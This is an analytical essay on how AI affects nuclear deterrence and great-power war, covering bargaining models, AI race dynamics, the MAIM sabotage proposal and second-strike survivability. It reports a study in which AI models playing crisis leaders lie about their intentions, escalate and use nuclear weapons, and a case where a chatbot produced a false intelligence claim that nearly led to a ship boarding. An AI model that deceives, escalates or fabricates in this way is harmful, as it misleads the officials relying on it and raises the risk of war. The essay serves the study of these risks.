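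Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, but B puts A's chance at 40%. A expects to get 0.6 by fighting (0.7 minus the cost), so it demands at least that much. B expects to keep 0.5 by fighting (0.6 minus the cost), so it will concede at most 0.5. No division of the prize satisfies both, so they fight.

A settlement exists only if the gap between the two estimates is no larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here the gap is 0.3 and the combined costs are 0.2, so no settlement exists. The table shows the same estimates with higher costs of war.

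| Cost of war to each side | A demands at least | B concedes at most | Room for a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 100 | Nothing | Everything | The whole prize |

Two rivals' estimates of the probability that one of them would win a war can't differ by more than 1. So if their combined losses from fighting would exceed the value of what is at stake, optimism about winning can't rule out a settlement that both prefer to war. This is the crystal ball effect in terms of bargaining. Nuclear rivals can disagree sharply about who would win and still both prefer almost any deal to war.

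A weapon that only somewhat increased the losses from war wouldn't have this effect. A nuclear power could also lose the protection if it became too optimistic about escaping retaliation. If A were 99.9% sure that its AI could disable all of B's nuclear weapons, its expected loss from retaliation would fall from 100 to 0.1, and its situation would again match the top row.

In this account, doubt alone doesn't cause war. Two governments that both put A's chance of winning at 50% can settle, even if neither has much confidence in the figure. But poor evidence makes their estimates more likely to diverge. Suppose that A's true chance is 50%, that each side's estimate contains an independent random error, and that by fighting each side would lose 10% of the value of what is in dispute. If the typical error is 5 percentage points, the chance that A's estimate exceeds B's by enough to rule out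 a deal is only 0.2%. If the typical error is 20 points, the chance is 24%. For technology that no one has used in a major war, the typical error is probably closer to 20 points.

The two sides could in principle share what they know, but Fearon pointed out that each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Delaney applies this argument to AI in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* and expects the problem to get worse as developers keep their best models internal for longer.

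A good objection to this is that if B is willing to fight, B must have some reason for confidence, so A should lower its estimate of its own chances. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay proved in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that two fully rational leaders reasoning this way will not fight out of mutual optimism, provided that either can insist on a settlement. Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in 2011 that this result depends mostly on that condition. In the usual bargaining model, one side makes an offer and the other can attack instead of accepting it, so optimism can still cause war.

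Real leaders are also less careful than the ones Fey and Ramsay describe. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott 2026) reviews research that finds overconfidence in most groups, including national security officials. People find it easier to think of reasons they are right than reasons they might be wrong. Weather forecasters largely overcome this for rain because they predict it often and soon learn whether they were right. Leaders get almost no such practice with nuclear crises or untested weapons.

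McDermott thinks overconfidence grows when nobody knows how a technology will perform, because its advocates can describe the benefits without having to face the failures. American defence contractors and officers were overconfident about the V-22 Osprey aircraft before crashes killed more than sixty people. The danger is greatest with rulers who face few institutional limits and choose advisers for loyalty, since nobody around them may understand the technology or dare to explain its faults. McDermott argues from general psychology and does not test the argument on decisions about AI. It does suggest that leaders may not feel uncertain about AI even when its performance is uncertain.

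### When power is about to shift

Fearon's other main explanation for war, the commitment problem, applies even if both sides agree on the facts. Suppose one state is growing stronger. It would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is strong. Its rival may therefore attack while it still can.

Let *a* be the declining state's chance of winning a war now and *b* its chance next year. War costs it *c*, and *s* is the share of the prize's long-run value that comes from holding it this year. Attacking now is worth *a* − *c*. If the state waits, the rising state can at most hand over the whole prize for this year, worth *s*. From next year on, the declining state can count only on what it could get by fighting then. It therefore attacks if

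*a* − *c* > *s* + (1 − *s*)(*b* − *c*).

Suppose a declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war now, fighting would do it damage worth 10% of the prize, and this year accounts for a tenth of the prize's value. Attacking is then worth 40% of the prize. If the state's chance of winning will drop to 20% next year, waiting is worth at most 19%, so it attacks. Both states would be better off with a permanent deal that gave the declining state 45% of the prize, but both governments know that the rising state could break the deal next year and offer 10%.

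Whether the declining state has a reason to attack depends heavily on how fast power shifts. If the same fall from 50% to 20% takes ten years, at three points a year, it never has a reason to attack, because each year the rising state can offer enough to make up for the small loss of power. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several seemingly different causes of war share the same mechanism, in which power shifts quickly and by more than the states save by avoiding a war. AI raises this concern because a lead might grow a lot within a single year.

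Nuclear weapons normally deter preventive attacks too. If war means a loss of 100, attacking is worth −99.5, and the declining state does better by conceding the whole prize. This assumes that the state would lose only the prize, but a government might fear eventually losing its independence to a rival whose AI lead has become permanent. The earlier calculation for a frightened government covers this case, with a gain of 1 from a successful strike, a loss of 100 from retaliation, and an assumed loss of 50 from permanent domination by the rival.

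| Chance that the rival's lead becomes permanent | Expected loss from waiting | Confidence needed in a first strike |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 94% |
| 50% | 25 | 74% |
| 90% | 45 | 54% |

So doubt about what AI can do makes this kind of attack less tempting. A leader who thinks talk of permanent dominance is mostly hype has little reason to risk nuclear war over it.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might start wars over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. The RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It finds that a state is more likely to attack preventively to keep its own monopoly on AGI than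 to stop a rival from getting one. This makes sense, because a state that already has AGI knows what it can do and may be able to use it in the attack, while a state that is behind would be attacking a stronger rival over a technology that might never work.

The risk also depends on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI infers from this part of the RAND work that experts who persuade governments that AI will transform the world may also give them a reason to attack.

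Fearon himself argues, in a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to each other despite AI, because a disarming strike would be enormously complex and no one could rehearse it. In his view, even a country with a huge economic and conventional military lead from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If he is right, a nuclear power that falls behind in AI should not expect to lose its independence, and the expected losses in the table shrink towards zero.

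Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders think is possible. A government might attack because it fears its rival will soon be able to launch a disarming strike, even if no such strike is feasible. This is compatible with Fearon's account of the actual balance of power, because Mueller is describing how leaders could misjudge that balance.

Sarah Kreps suggests in the collection that a faster and more open race would be safer because it would shorten the period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. Miles Brundage disagrees, since racing also leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. The commitment problem is another reason for concern about speed, because a faster race makes power shift further each year, which gives the declining state more to gain by attacking at once.

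If states are tempted to attack because they fear a rival's permanent lead, they can reduce the temptation by making a lead matter less. RAND has proposed a strategy called "AGI Rideout", under which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. A country that expects to survive falling behind for a time has less reason to start a war to prevent it.

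### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a clear danger of catastrophe will not restrain states in an AI race. In the model, two states each decide when to deploy AGI, at a cost of *I*. With probability *π*, the AGI works as intended and is worth *V*. Otherwise it causes a global catastrophe in which each state loses *D*. More time on safety research raises *π*. The state that comes second gets a share *S* of the prize, which Tan sets near zero by assuming that the winner would dominate the loser in every field.

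Tan first works out the nuclear case for comparison. Here *π* is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *V* is the gain, and *D* is the cost of retaliation. A state that holds back keeps the peace, which counts as zero. Striking pays only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

When *I* is zero, this is the earlier first-strike formula, solved for the gain instead of the chance of success. The worse the retaliation would be, the larger the gain has to be before a state attacks. If *I* is 1 and *π* is 50%, the gain has to exceed 102 when *D* is 100, and 1,002 when *D* is 1,000.

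In the AI race, the state that deploys first expects (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*. The other state expects *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*. The catastrophe hits both, so (1 − *π*)*D* appears in both expressions and cancels when a state compares them. The state prefers to go first if

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

The loss from a catastrophe, *D*, no longer affects whether a state deploys. With the same numbers and nothing for the loser, a state deploys once AGI is worth more than 2, whether *D* is 100 or 1,000. But when *D* is 100, the state that deploys expects a net gain only if AGI is worth more than 102. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 10, the first state to deploy expects −46 and the other expects −50, so each would rather be first even though both expect to lose heavily. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

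The race becomes even more dangerous when a state is optimistic about its own safety work. If it thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 40% chance, then with *D* at 100 it would rather deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing. In that case, an accident that raised everyone's estimate of *D* could speed up the race.

The conclusion depends on two strong assumptions. One is that the rival will deploy if the state doesn't. If both hold back, each gets zero, which is much better than −46. In the example, a state should hold back unless it is more than 92% (46 divided by 50) sure that its rival would otherwise deploy. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000, the threshold would rise to more than 99%. So once a state has some doubt about its rival's plans, a worse catastrophe does encourage restraint.

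RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result with a different model. As Tan summarises it, mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from AGI going wrong is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan answers that the RAND model describes the choice before a race starts, whereas in a race already under way each side assumes the other will accelerate. That may be true of today's governments, but it is a claim about what they believe, which the mathematics can't establish.

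The other assumption is that the winner takes everything. If the loser kept a quarter of the prize, AGI would have to be worth 4 instead of 2 before a state in the example would deploy it to be first. If the loser kept 45%, AGI would have to be worth 20. With an equal split, no state would deploy just to be first. The suicide region closes only when the loser's share reaches 49.5%, so treaties that shared a little of the wealth would not help much.

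But the loser in Tan's model loses its sovereignty as well as wealth, and it cannot retaliate. A loser with missile submarines could retaliate and would keep its sovereignty, so the winner's prize would not include conquest and *V* would be much smaller. Retaliation against a state that used AI to dominate others would also fall on that state in particular, so it would not cancel out. Tan relies on the same principle in proposing that developers post a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate.

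We can therefore learn little from the model about threats of retaliation, because *D* in the AI race is the harm from an accident. In the model, a state that leaves the race to its rival is still exposed to an AI catastrophe. This differs from nuclear deterrence, where a state can avoid retaliation by not attacking.

### The case for caution

In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that doubt, usually seen as a danger, can preserve nuclear deterrence. Many strategists fear that AI will let a state find and destroy all its enemy's nuclear forces, but Geist thinks AI may be at least as useful for deceiving the enemy. A defender could use it as a "fog of war machine", producing convincing decoys and false signals that corrupt the data the attacker's AI searches. The attacker then couldn't trust its picture of the battlefield enough to be confident of a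 disarming strike.

Another argument for caution comes from Schelling's idea of the threat that leaves something to chance, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, but a state might take a step that carries a small risk of one. That risk may persuade its rival to stay well away from the dispute.

Untested AI could add to this kind of risk, because nobody could be sure how two sides' systems would react to each other. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, finds that most of the military AI qualities she examines can both strengthen and weaken deterrence. If a state hands decisions to AI agents, its threats may become more believable, since no leader can lose their nerve at the last minute. AI's speed also helps, because it gives the rival less chance to stop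 the punishment.

But the same qualities make it harder to assure a rival that it will be spared if it complies, because the state may be unable to recall its agents or stop a very fast punishment. The opacity of AI systems also makes it harder to send clear signals. Lonergan does see a possible benefit, but only if the AI is reliable. Better intelligence could help a state understand its rival, which would make it less likely to blunder into war.

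A dislike of unknown odds could make a leader either more cautious or more willing to attack. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, and later experiments confirmed this. Attacking with an untested system is a bet with unknown odds, but so is waiting while a rival builds something that might be decisive.

How much doubt it takes to restrain an attacker depends on how much damage the attacker would suffer if the strike failed. Suppose an AI system forecasts a 99.5% chance that a first strike will succeed, but the government thinks there is a 5% chance that the forecast is worthless, in which case the chance of success is 50%. The overall chance of success is then about 97%. The government needs a 99% chance to attack a nuclear power, so its small doubt about the system is enough to stop the attack. If the victim can retaliate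 only with AI, and the likely damage is half the gain from a successful strike, the government needs only a 33% chance, and the same doubt would not change its decision.

Geist's argument is therefore encouraging about nuclear deterrence in a world with AI, but it doesn't show that AI could replace nuclear deterrence. Leaders who think they could bear a failure may still gamble, as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

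Deception also carries a risk that the optimistic version leaves out, because an attacker who believes a false picture may strike with misplaced confidence. Geist's fog helps most if the rival's generals know that their information may be false.

### Wargames and simulations

Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer directly tested the effects of doubt and confidence in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). In their wargame, 580 players worked in teams as the leaders of a fictional nuclear-armed state in a crisis with another. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command system might have a cyber vulnerability, some learned that they had a way to attack the rival's system, and others learned both or neither.

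Teams that feared for their own command system did not rush to use nuclear weapons before they lost them, which supports the case for caution. Teams that had a cyber weapon posed the greater danger, because overconfidence in it encouraged aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear forces. Vulnerability also made some teams more willing to automate the launch of nuclear weapons or delegate the decision, though this risk was less immediate.

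The teams faced the same crisis with different cyber information, so we can learn more from comparing them than from a single historical case. But the players knew that nobody would die, and few of them had advised a head of government in a real crisis. Teams with a cyber weapon were also told they had it, whereas a real government would have to decide whether to believe its own hackers. Cyberattacks on command systems are only one capability that frontier AI might provide. Still, the result fits the mutual optimism account well, since confidence in a secret advantage did more harm than fear of a secret weakness.

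In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced the human players with AI models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, and could lie. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen move with a more violent one, and only the side whose move was changed knew it was an accident.

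No model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even when losing badly. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. When both sides found each other's threats believable, the conflict sped up, which is the opposite of what deterrence theory predicts. The models readily used nuclear weapons but rarely launched all-out attacks on the enemy's homeland.

GPT-5.2 lost all its games against the other two models when there was no time limit, partly because it was passive, but won 75% of those with a deadline. When it faced defeat by a fixed date, it became willing to launch strategic nuclear attacks. This resembles the commitment problem, in which a state attacks when it would otherwise wait, because its chances are about to run out.

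The experiment is small, and newer models have replaced the ones Payne tested. The set-up may also have encouraged escalation, because every game had to produce a winner and the models faced no real losses. An earlier study that Payne cites compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. So the results are weak evidence about how human leaders would behave with an AI advantage. They matter more for governments that take advice from models in a crisis, because that advice may lean towards escalation when a leader is trying to de-escalate.

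### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false and that an AI chatbot had produced its central claim.

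Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary, checked work. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials stopped the operation after looking more closely at the underlying intelligence.

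The story relies on four anonymous sources. Schuler notes that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command did not immediately comment either. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

This episode reveals a weakness in the case for caution, which assumes that leaders know when to doubt. The officers who received the report couldn't see that its central claim came from a chatbot, so they didn't know how uncertain it was. Schuler adds that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and have no common standard for checking what they produce. The episode doesn't test mutual optimism, because nobody in it gambled on having better AI than China.

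*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) treats the incident as a more realistic path to human extinction than a rogue AI, and stresses that humans directly supervised the chatbot throughout. This overstates how close the two countries came to war. China might have answered a boarding with a protest or a seizure of its own, and many more decisions would have had to go wrong before anyone used a nuclear weapon. Human checking also worked, though only after the aircraft had taken off.

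## Can a threat to sabotage AI projects do the work of assured retaliation?

Frontier AI looks too uncertain a weapon to replace nuclear retaliation, but states might still restrain each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Arnold criticised. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named it after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could expect to survive attacking the other.

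### The proposal

Deterrence by sabotage rests on the premise that no great power will stand by while a rival gains a decisive strategic advantage. A state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals, even nuclear-armed ones. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Rivals have reason to fear both outcomes, so they will want to stop the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage could stop it, because frontier AI depends on huge data centres. If governments know that any bid for AI dominance will be sabotaged, they have little reason to attempt one.

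Rivals would escalate in steps, beginning with espionage to learn what a project is doing and then using covert sabotage to degrade it. If that failed, they could turn to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres. Beyond that, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

To keep escalation from leading to war, states would tell each other what they regard as a threat and how they would respond. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people. They would also leave their projects somewhat vulnerable to sabotage, since a rival that can't sabotage a fortified project may go to war over it. Later they would open their projects to inspection.

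Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that the argument for deterrence by sabotage includes both a forecast that states will behave this way and a recommendation that they should. Assuming the United States leads, he divides the forecast into three steps. China must expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (about 70% likely). It must then do enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months (60%), and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Together these give about a 25% chance that the forecast holds. The probabilities are one researcher's judgements, but steps this doubtful make it hard to call the deterrence "assured".

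### Prevention instead of punishment

Nuclear retaliation would destroy a society, while sabotage would normally destroy only a project. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its superintelligence programme whether it gives the programme up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try.

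Applying the earlier first-strike formula to the race shows how much this matters. Suppose winning the race is worth 10. If failure brought nuclear retaliation and a loss of 100, a state would need to be more than 91% sure of success before it tried. If failure meant losing only a project worth 1, it would need to be more than 9% sure. Sabotage therefore deters by itself only if it works more than 91% of the time, which makes it deterrence by denial rather than by punishment.

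Sabotage also differs from nuclear retaliation in its timing. Nuclear retaliation comes only after an attack, but a saboteur has to act before the event it fears, so it must use force first, against a rival that may not have attacked anyone. In one respect this makes the threat easier to believe, because sabotage might still prevent the harm, while retaliating after a nuclear attack saves nobody.

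Sabotage also needs a trigger. A nuclear strike on a city is unmistakable, but an AI project becomes more capable gradually, and no single step looks like an attack. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list seven features that make nuclear retaliation reliable, including clear knowledge of who attacked and confidence that the retaliation will get through. They judge that MAIM lacks four of the seven and may lack the other three.

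Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this is the wrong test because MAIM relies on preemption, not retaliation. They add, correctly, that MAIM works even if nobody can trace the sabotage, since a state that expects an anonymous attack on its project has the same reason not to start. This is an advantage over a threat to punish.

But strategists usually reserve "preemption" for an attack on an enemy who is about to attack. Sabotaging a project because of what a rival might later do with it is a preventive attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war, so the saboteur is defending itself. The saboteur's allies might accept this, but the state that had just lost a data centre probably wouldn't, and its government would decide how to respond.

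Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War balance by relying on a standing threat to strike first.

### When sabotage pays

Suppose a government sees some chance that a rival's project will end in permanent domination. As before, domination counts as a loss of 50 and nuclear war as a loss of 100. A cyberattack has a 50% chance of stopping the project and a 2% chance of leading to nuclear war. Missile strikes on data centres have an 80% chance of stopping it and a 30% chance of leading to nuclear war. These probabilities are illustrative. The table shows the government's expected loss from each choice. In one column, the rival has hardened its networks so well that a cyberattack has only a 5% chance of stopping the project.

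| Chance that the project leads to domination | Wait | Cyberattack | Cyberattack on hardened networks | Missile strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 30.1 |
| 10% | 5 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 31 |
| 50% | 25 | 14.5 | 25.8 | 35 |
| 90% | 45 | 24.5 | 44.8 | 39 |

If a rival's AI project is easy to hack, waiting is the best choice only while the chance of domination is below 8%. Above that, a cyberattack is better. If the rival has hardened its networks, waiting is best until the chance reaches about 75%, and missile strikes are best above that. Better security therefore makes waiting the best choice over a much wider range of risk, but it also makes any attack far more dangerous.

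Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that frontier projects may become very hard to hack, partly because developers can use large numbers of AI agents to fix bugs. A deterrence regime would then depend on missiles alone. A government might fire on a data centre in the mistaken belief that it was training the most advanced model yet.

Deterrence depends just as much on whether the racing state expects to gain from racing. In this example, winning is again worth 10 and a wrecked project is worth −1. If the state expects a cyberattack that works half the time, the race is worth 2.5 to it, even with the 2% risk of war, so it races. If it expects missile strikes, the race is worth −28.8, so it holds back. Almost all of that difference comes from the 30% risk of nuclear war. Without that risk, the race would still be worth 1.2, even though the strikes work four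 times out of five. The strikes deter here because they might start a nuclear war, so MAIM gets most of its deterrent force from nuclear weapons.

Some critics make a more extreme game-theoretic argument that the prize could be unlimited, so racing beats restraint however often sabotage succeeds. But that reasoning would also justify risking a nuclear war, and it leaves out the chance that superintelligence would be a disaster for the winner. Still, a government would find sabotage a weak deterrent if it thought the prize, even if limited, was worth many times the cost of a data centre.

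### Where is the line?

If AI does a quarter of a rival's research this year, a third next year and half the year after, no single increase clearly justifies a crisis. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem, because the leading state can reach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to provoke a response.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states could draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that runs without human researchers. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a rival state had a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI on their own. They also argue that the line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to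 be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. They add that governments could clarify the line through talks, and if talks failed, minor sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far.

The power grid is only a loose comparison, because a blackout is public, while a company could hand its research over to AI without any outward sign. Arnold doubts that spies would notice in time. The vague threat also did not prevent smaller attacks, such as those on American water systems in 2026. A vague line may deter the worst acts but still allow every step that leads up to them, and a state would approach superintelligence through such steps.

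MAIM also depends on how fast AI advances. In *Refining MAIM*, which compares MAIM with the standard conditions for deterrence, David Abecassis argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. That would give rivals time to act, but Delaney points out that MAIM works only at intermediate speeds, because China may not see very fast progress coming and has no reason to sabotage progress so slow that it may never give the United States a decisive lead.

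MAIM also requires officials in Washington and Beijing to accept a contested forecast about AI before a crisis comes, and to know that the other side accepts it too. Leaders in nuclear crises needed no theory to fear the bomb, but, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, a state will slow down for fear of sabotage only if it believes that its rival thinks further progress would be intolerable.

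### Hidden and scattered projects

Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. Mazarr, restating the RAND commentary, says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In the strike model described earlier, however, hitting several dozen targets was enough to delay superintelligence by a few years. Whether sabotage works depends largely on how long a delay the attacker needs. Chip factories take years to replace, but a company that loses one training run can start another.

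Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also conclude that deterrence could slow AI down for a while but not stop it permanently. They argue that threats against big data centres can't stop researchers from finding better algorithms or engineers from designing better chips. Both gradually reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability, and better methods of training across many sites would make projects harder to find. Eventually, a state might not need a big data centre to go beyond today's frontier.

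Hendrycks and Khoja accept the time limit. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. They think data centres, company security and chip supply chains will all stay vulnerable during those years. A state could reduce some of these vulnerabilities, but only by spending time and money that it would rather put into the race.

They also say that MAIM is useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The threat could push that state towards less risky kinds of AI development, and the cost of protecting its project would slow it down. If the state pressed on despite repeated warnings and minor attacks, everyone would know what it intended. Delaney adds that a saboteur might not need to succeed, because a government persuaded that someone had tampered with its models might not dare to use them for military purposes.

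These replies make a fair case that sabotage could delay AI projects, which might be very valuable if safety researchers used the time well. But they don't show that sabotage would come near the 91% reliability needed in the earlier example. A state whose project has only been delayed is also far better able to try again than one that has lost its cities, and it will know what to protect next time.

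### From sabotage to war

A state threatened with sabotage can also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy, left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders would have to weigh that risk before attacking an American data centre, and they might decide to accept the risk of American superintelligence instead.

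Missile strikes would be worse because, as Delaney notes, China seems to have no long-range missiles that could hit the continental United States and that Washington could recognise as non-nuclear. American officers would have minutes to decide whether the missiles heading for Texas were carrying ordinary explosives. This makes the higher levels of escalation very frightening, but China's leaders would be just as frightened of resorting to them.

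Rehman and colleagues described the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja apply that description instead to the state seeking dominance. They also expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the stakes, noting that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their main reply is that most of the danger comes from the race itself. A frightened government with poor information about its rival's AI might attack with or without a written doctrine, and an escalation ladder at least gives it something to try before war.

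That last point is a good one, but their comparison of MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme doesn't help their case. Iran carried on enriching uranium after Stuxnet, the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and nine months later the two countries were at war. Years of sabotage delayed the bombing but didn't prevent it, even against a country with no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

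Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether MAIM or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk of nuclear war. Their uncertainty seems about right, since MAIM might replace some sudden attacks with smaller, earlier ones but would also make attacks on another nuclear power's AI a normal part of policy.

### The pressure to act early

A state that builds superintelligence before its rival attacks may be able to block the attack. The rival therefore can't safely wait for proof before attacking, and Mazarr and the other RAND researchers fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Governments with missile submarines don't face this kind of pressure.

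Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM reduces the pressure to start a preventive war. In their view, a country like Russia, with a weak AI industry, would be most tempted to start one if it lost all hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. As long as it expects sabotage to work later, it has less reason to go to war now.

The figures from the table support them. Suppose a rival's project has a 20% chance of becoming a serious threat by next year, with a 90% chance of leading to domination if it does, and an 80% chance of proving harmless. The government can attack only once. A cyberattack now gives an expected loss of 6.5. If a cyberattack would still work half the time next year, waiting to see how the project turns out lowers the expected loss to 4.9. If the rival will have hardened its networks by then, waiting raises the expected loss to 7.8, because missile strikes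 will be the best option left, so the government should attack now.

Vulnerable AI projects make a rival more patient, as Hendrycks and Khoja claim, and the most dangerous time is when one state is about to harden its projects. But this patience depends on both governments deliberately leaving their most valuable technology open to attack. Nuclear powers accepted that their cities were vulnerable mostly because they had no choice. A government that can protect its data centres is unlikely to leave them exposed to reassure its rival.

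### Protecting AI projects instead

Several RAND researchers would instead make AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI and the United States disperses, hides and defends its own. The United States would also prepare the rest of society for AI-enabled attacks, watch foreign AI projects closely and avoid falling far behind. Mazarr wants a state to keep enough ways to retaliate that no rival could expect to attack it unpunished. This is much closer to the logic of a second-strike force than MAIM is.

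In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also take inspiration from the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Their strategy is meant to get the United States through the transition without a disaster, whichever way the race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

As the table shows, hardening leaves a sufficiently frightened rival with missiles as its remaining option. Mazarr answers that rivals won't become that frightened, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country the chance to dominate the rest. The speed of AI progress in 2026 makes this harder to rely on, although factories and armed forces still change much more slowly than models. MAIM is unnecessary if he is right about the pace, but otherwise his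 own strategy has a dangerous period while the hardening is under way.

Hendrycks and colleagues last revised their paper in April 2025, and no government has publicly adopted MAIM since. American policy writers have taken up parts of it separately. *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda, calls the lack of a clear posture against theft and sabotage of American AI a significant gap and recommends committing in advance to responses such as economic sanctions. This would protect American projects from the kind of attack that MAIM depends on their remaining vulnerable to.

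Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in August 2026 that the United States should begin drills for responding to China's AI development, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. The Taiwanese news report *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (蕃新聞, 2026) says the options he discussed range from diplomacy and cyber operations to military strikes on Chinese data centres, and that he acknowledged such strikes could lead to all-out war. He also called for talks with China, and the two governments were then preparing their first formal dialogue on AI safety.

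Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, responded in September. He no longer holds an official post, so his view is not government policy. 蕃新聞 reports that he argued China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and hit back at American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and at the United States itself. Hu said he wanted to prevent a war by making the consequences of an attack clear. He called nuclear weapons China's final card and urged Beijing to keep building more of them.

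## Does AI weaken or strengthen nuclear second-strike forces?

China's nuclear force can serve as Hu's final card only if enough of its missiles would survive an American first strike. As long as they would, attacking China's homeland would be ruinous for the United States even if China fell behind in AI. If AI let the United States find, disable or shoot down nearly all of those missiles, China would lose that protection and the United States would gain a new means of attack.

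Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that deterrence will probably hold. They doubt AI will give an attacker a reliable enough way to destroy the weapons, stop the order to fire them, or shoot the missiles down. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (June 2026) that a country with a large AI lead might manage all three together. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position in between, that nuclear weapons protect a country without strong AI of its own only temporarily.

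### Why 95% is not enough

If a country has 200 warheads and a first strike destroys 95% of them, it has ten left, enough to hit ten cities. The table shows how much more effective the strike must be to destroy all 200, assuming the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each warhead.

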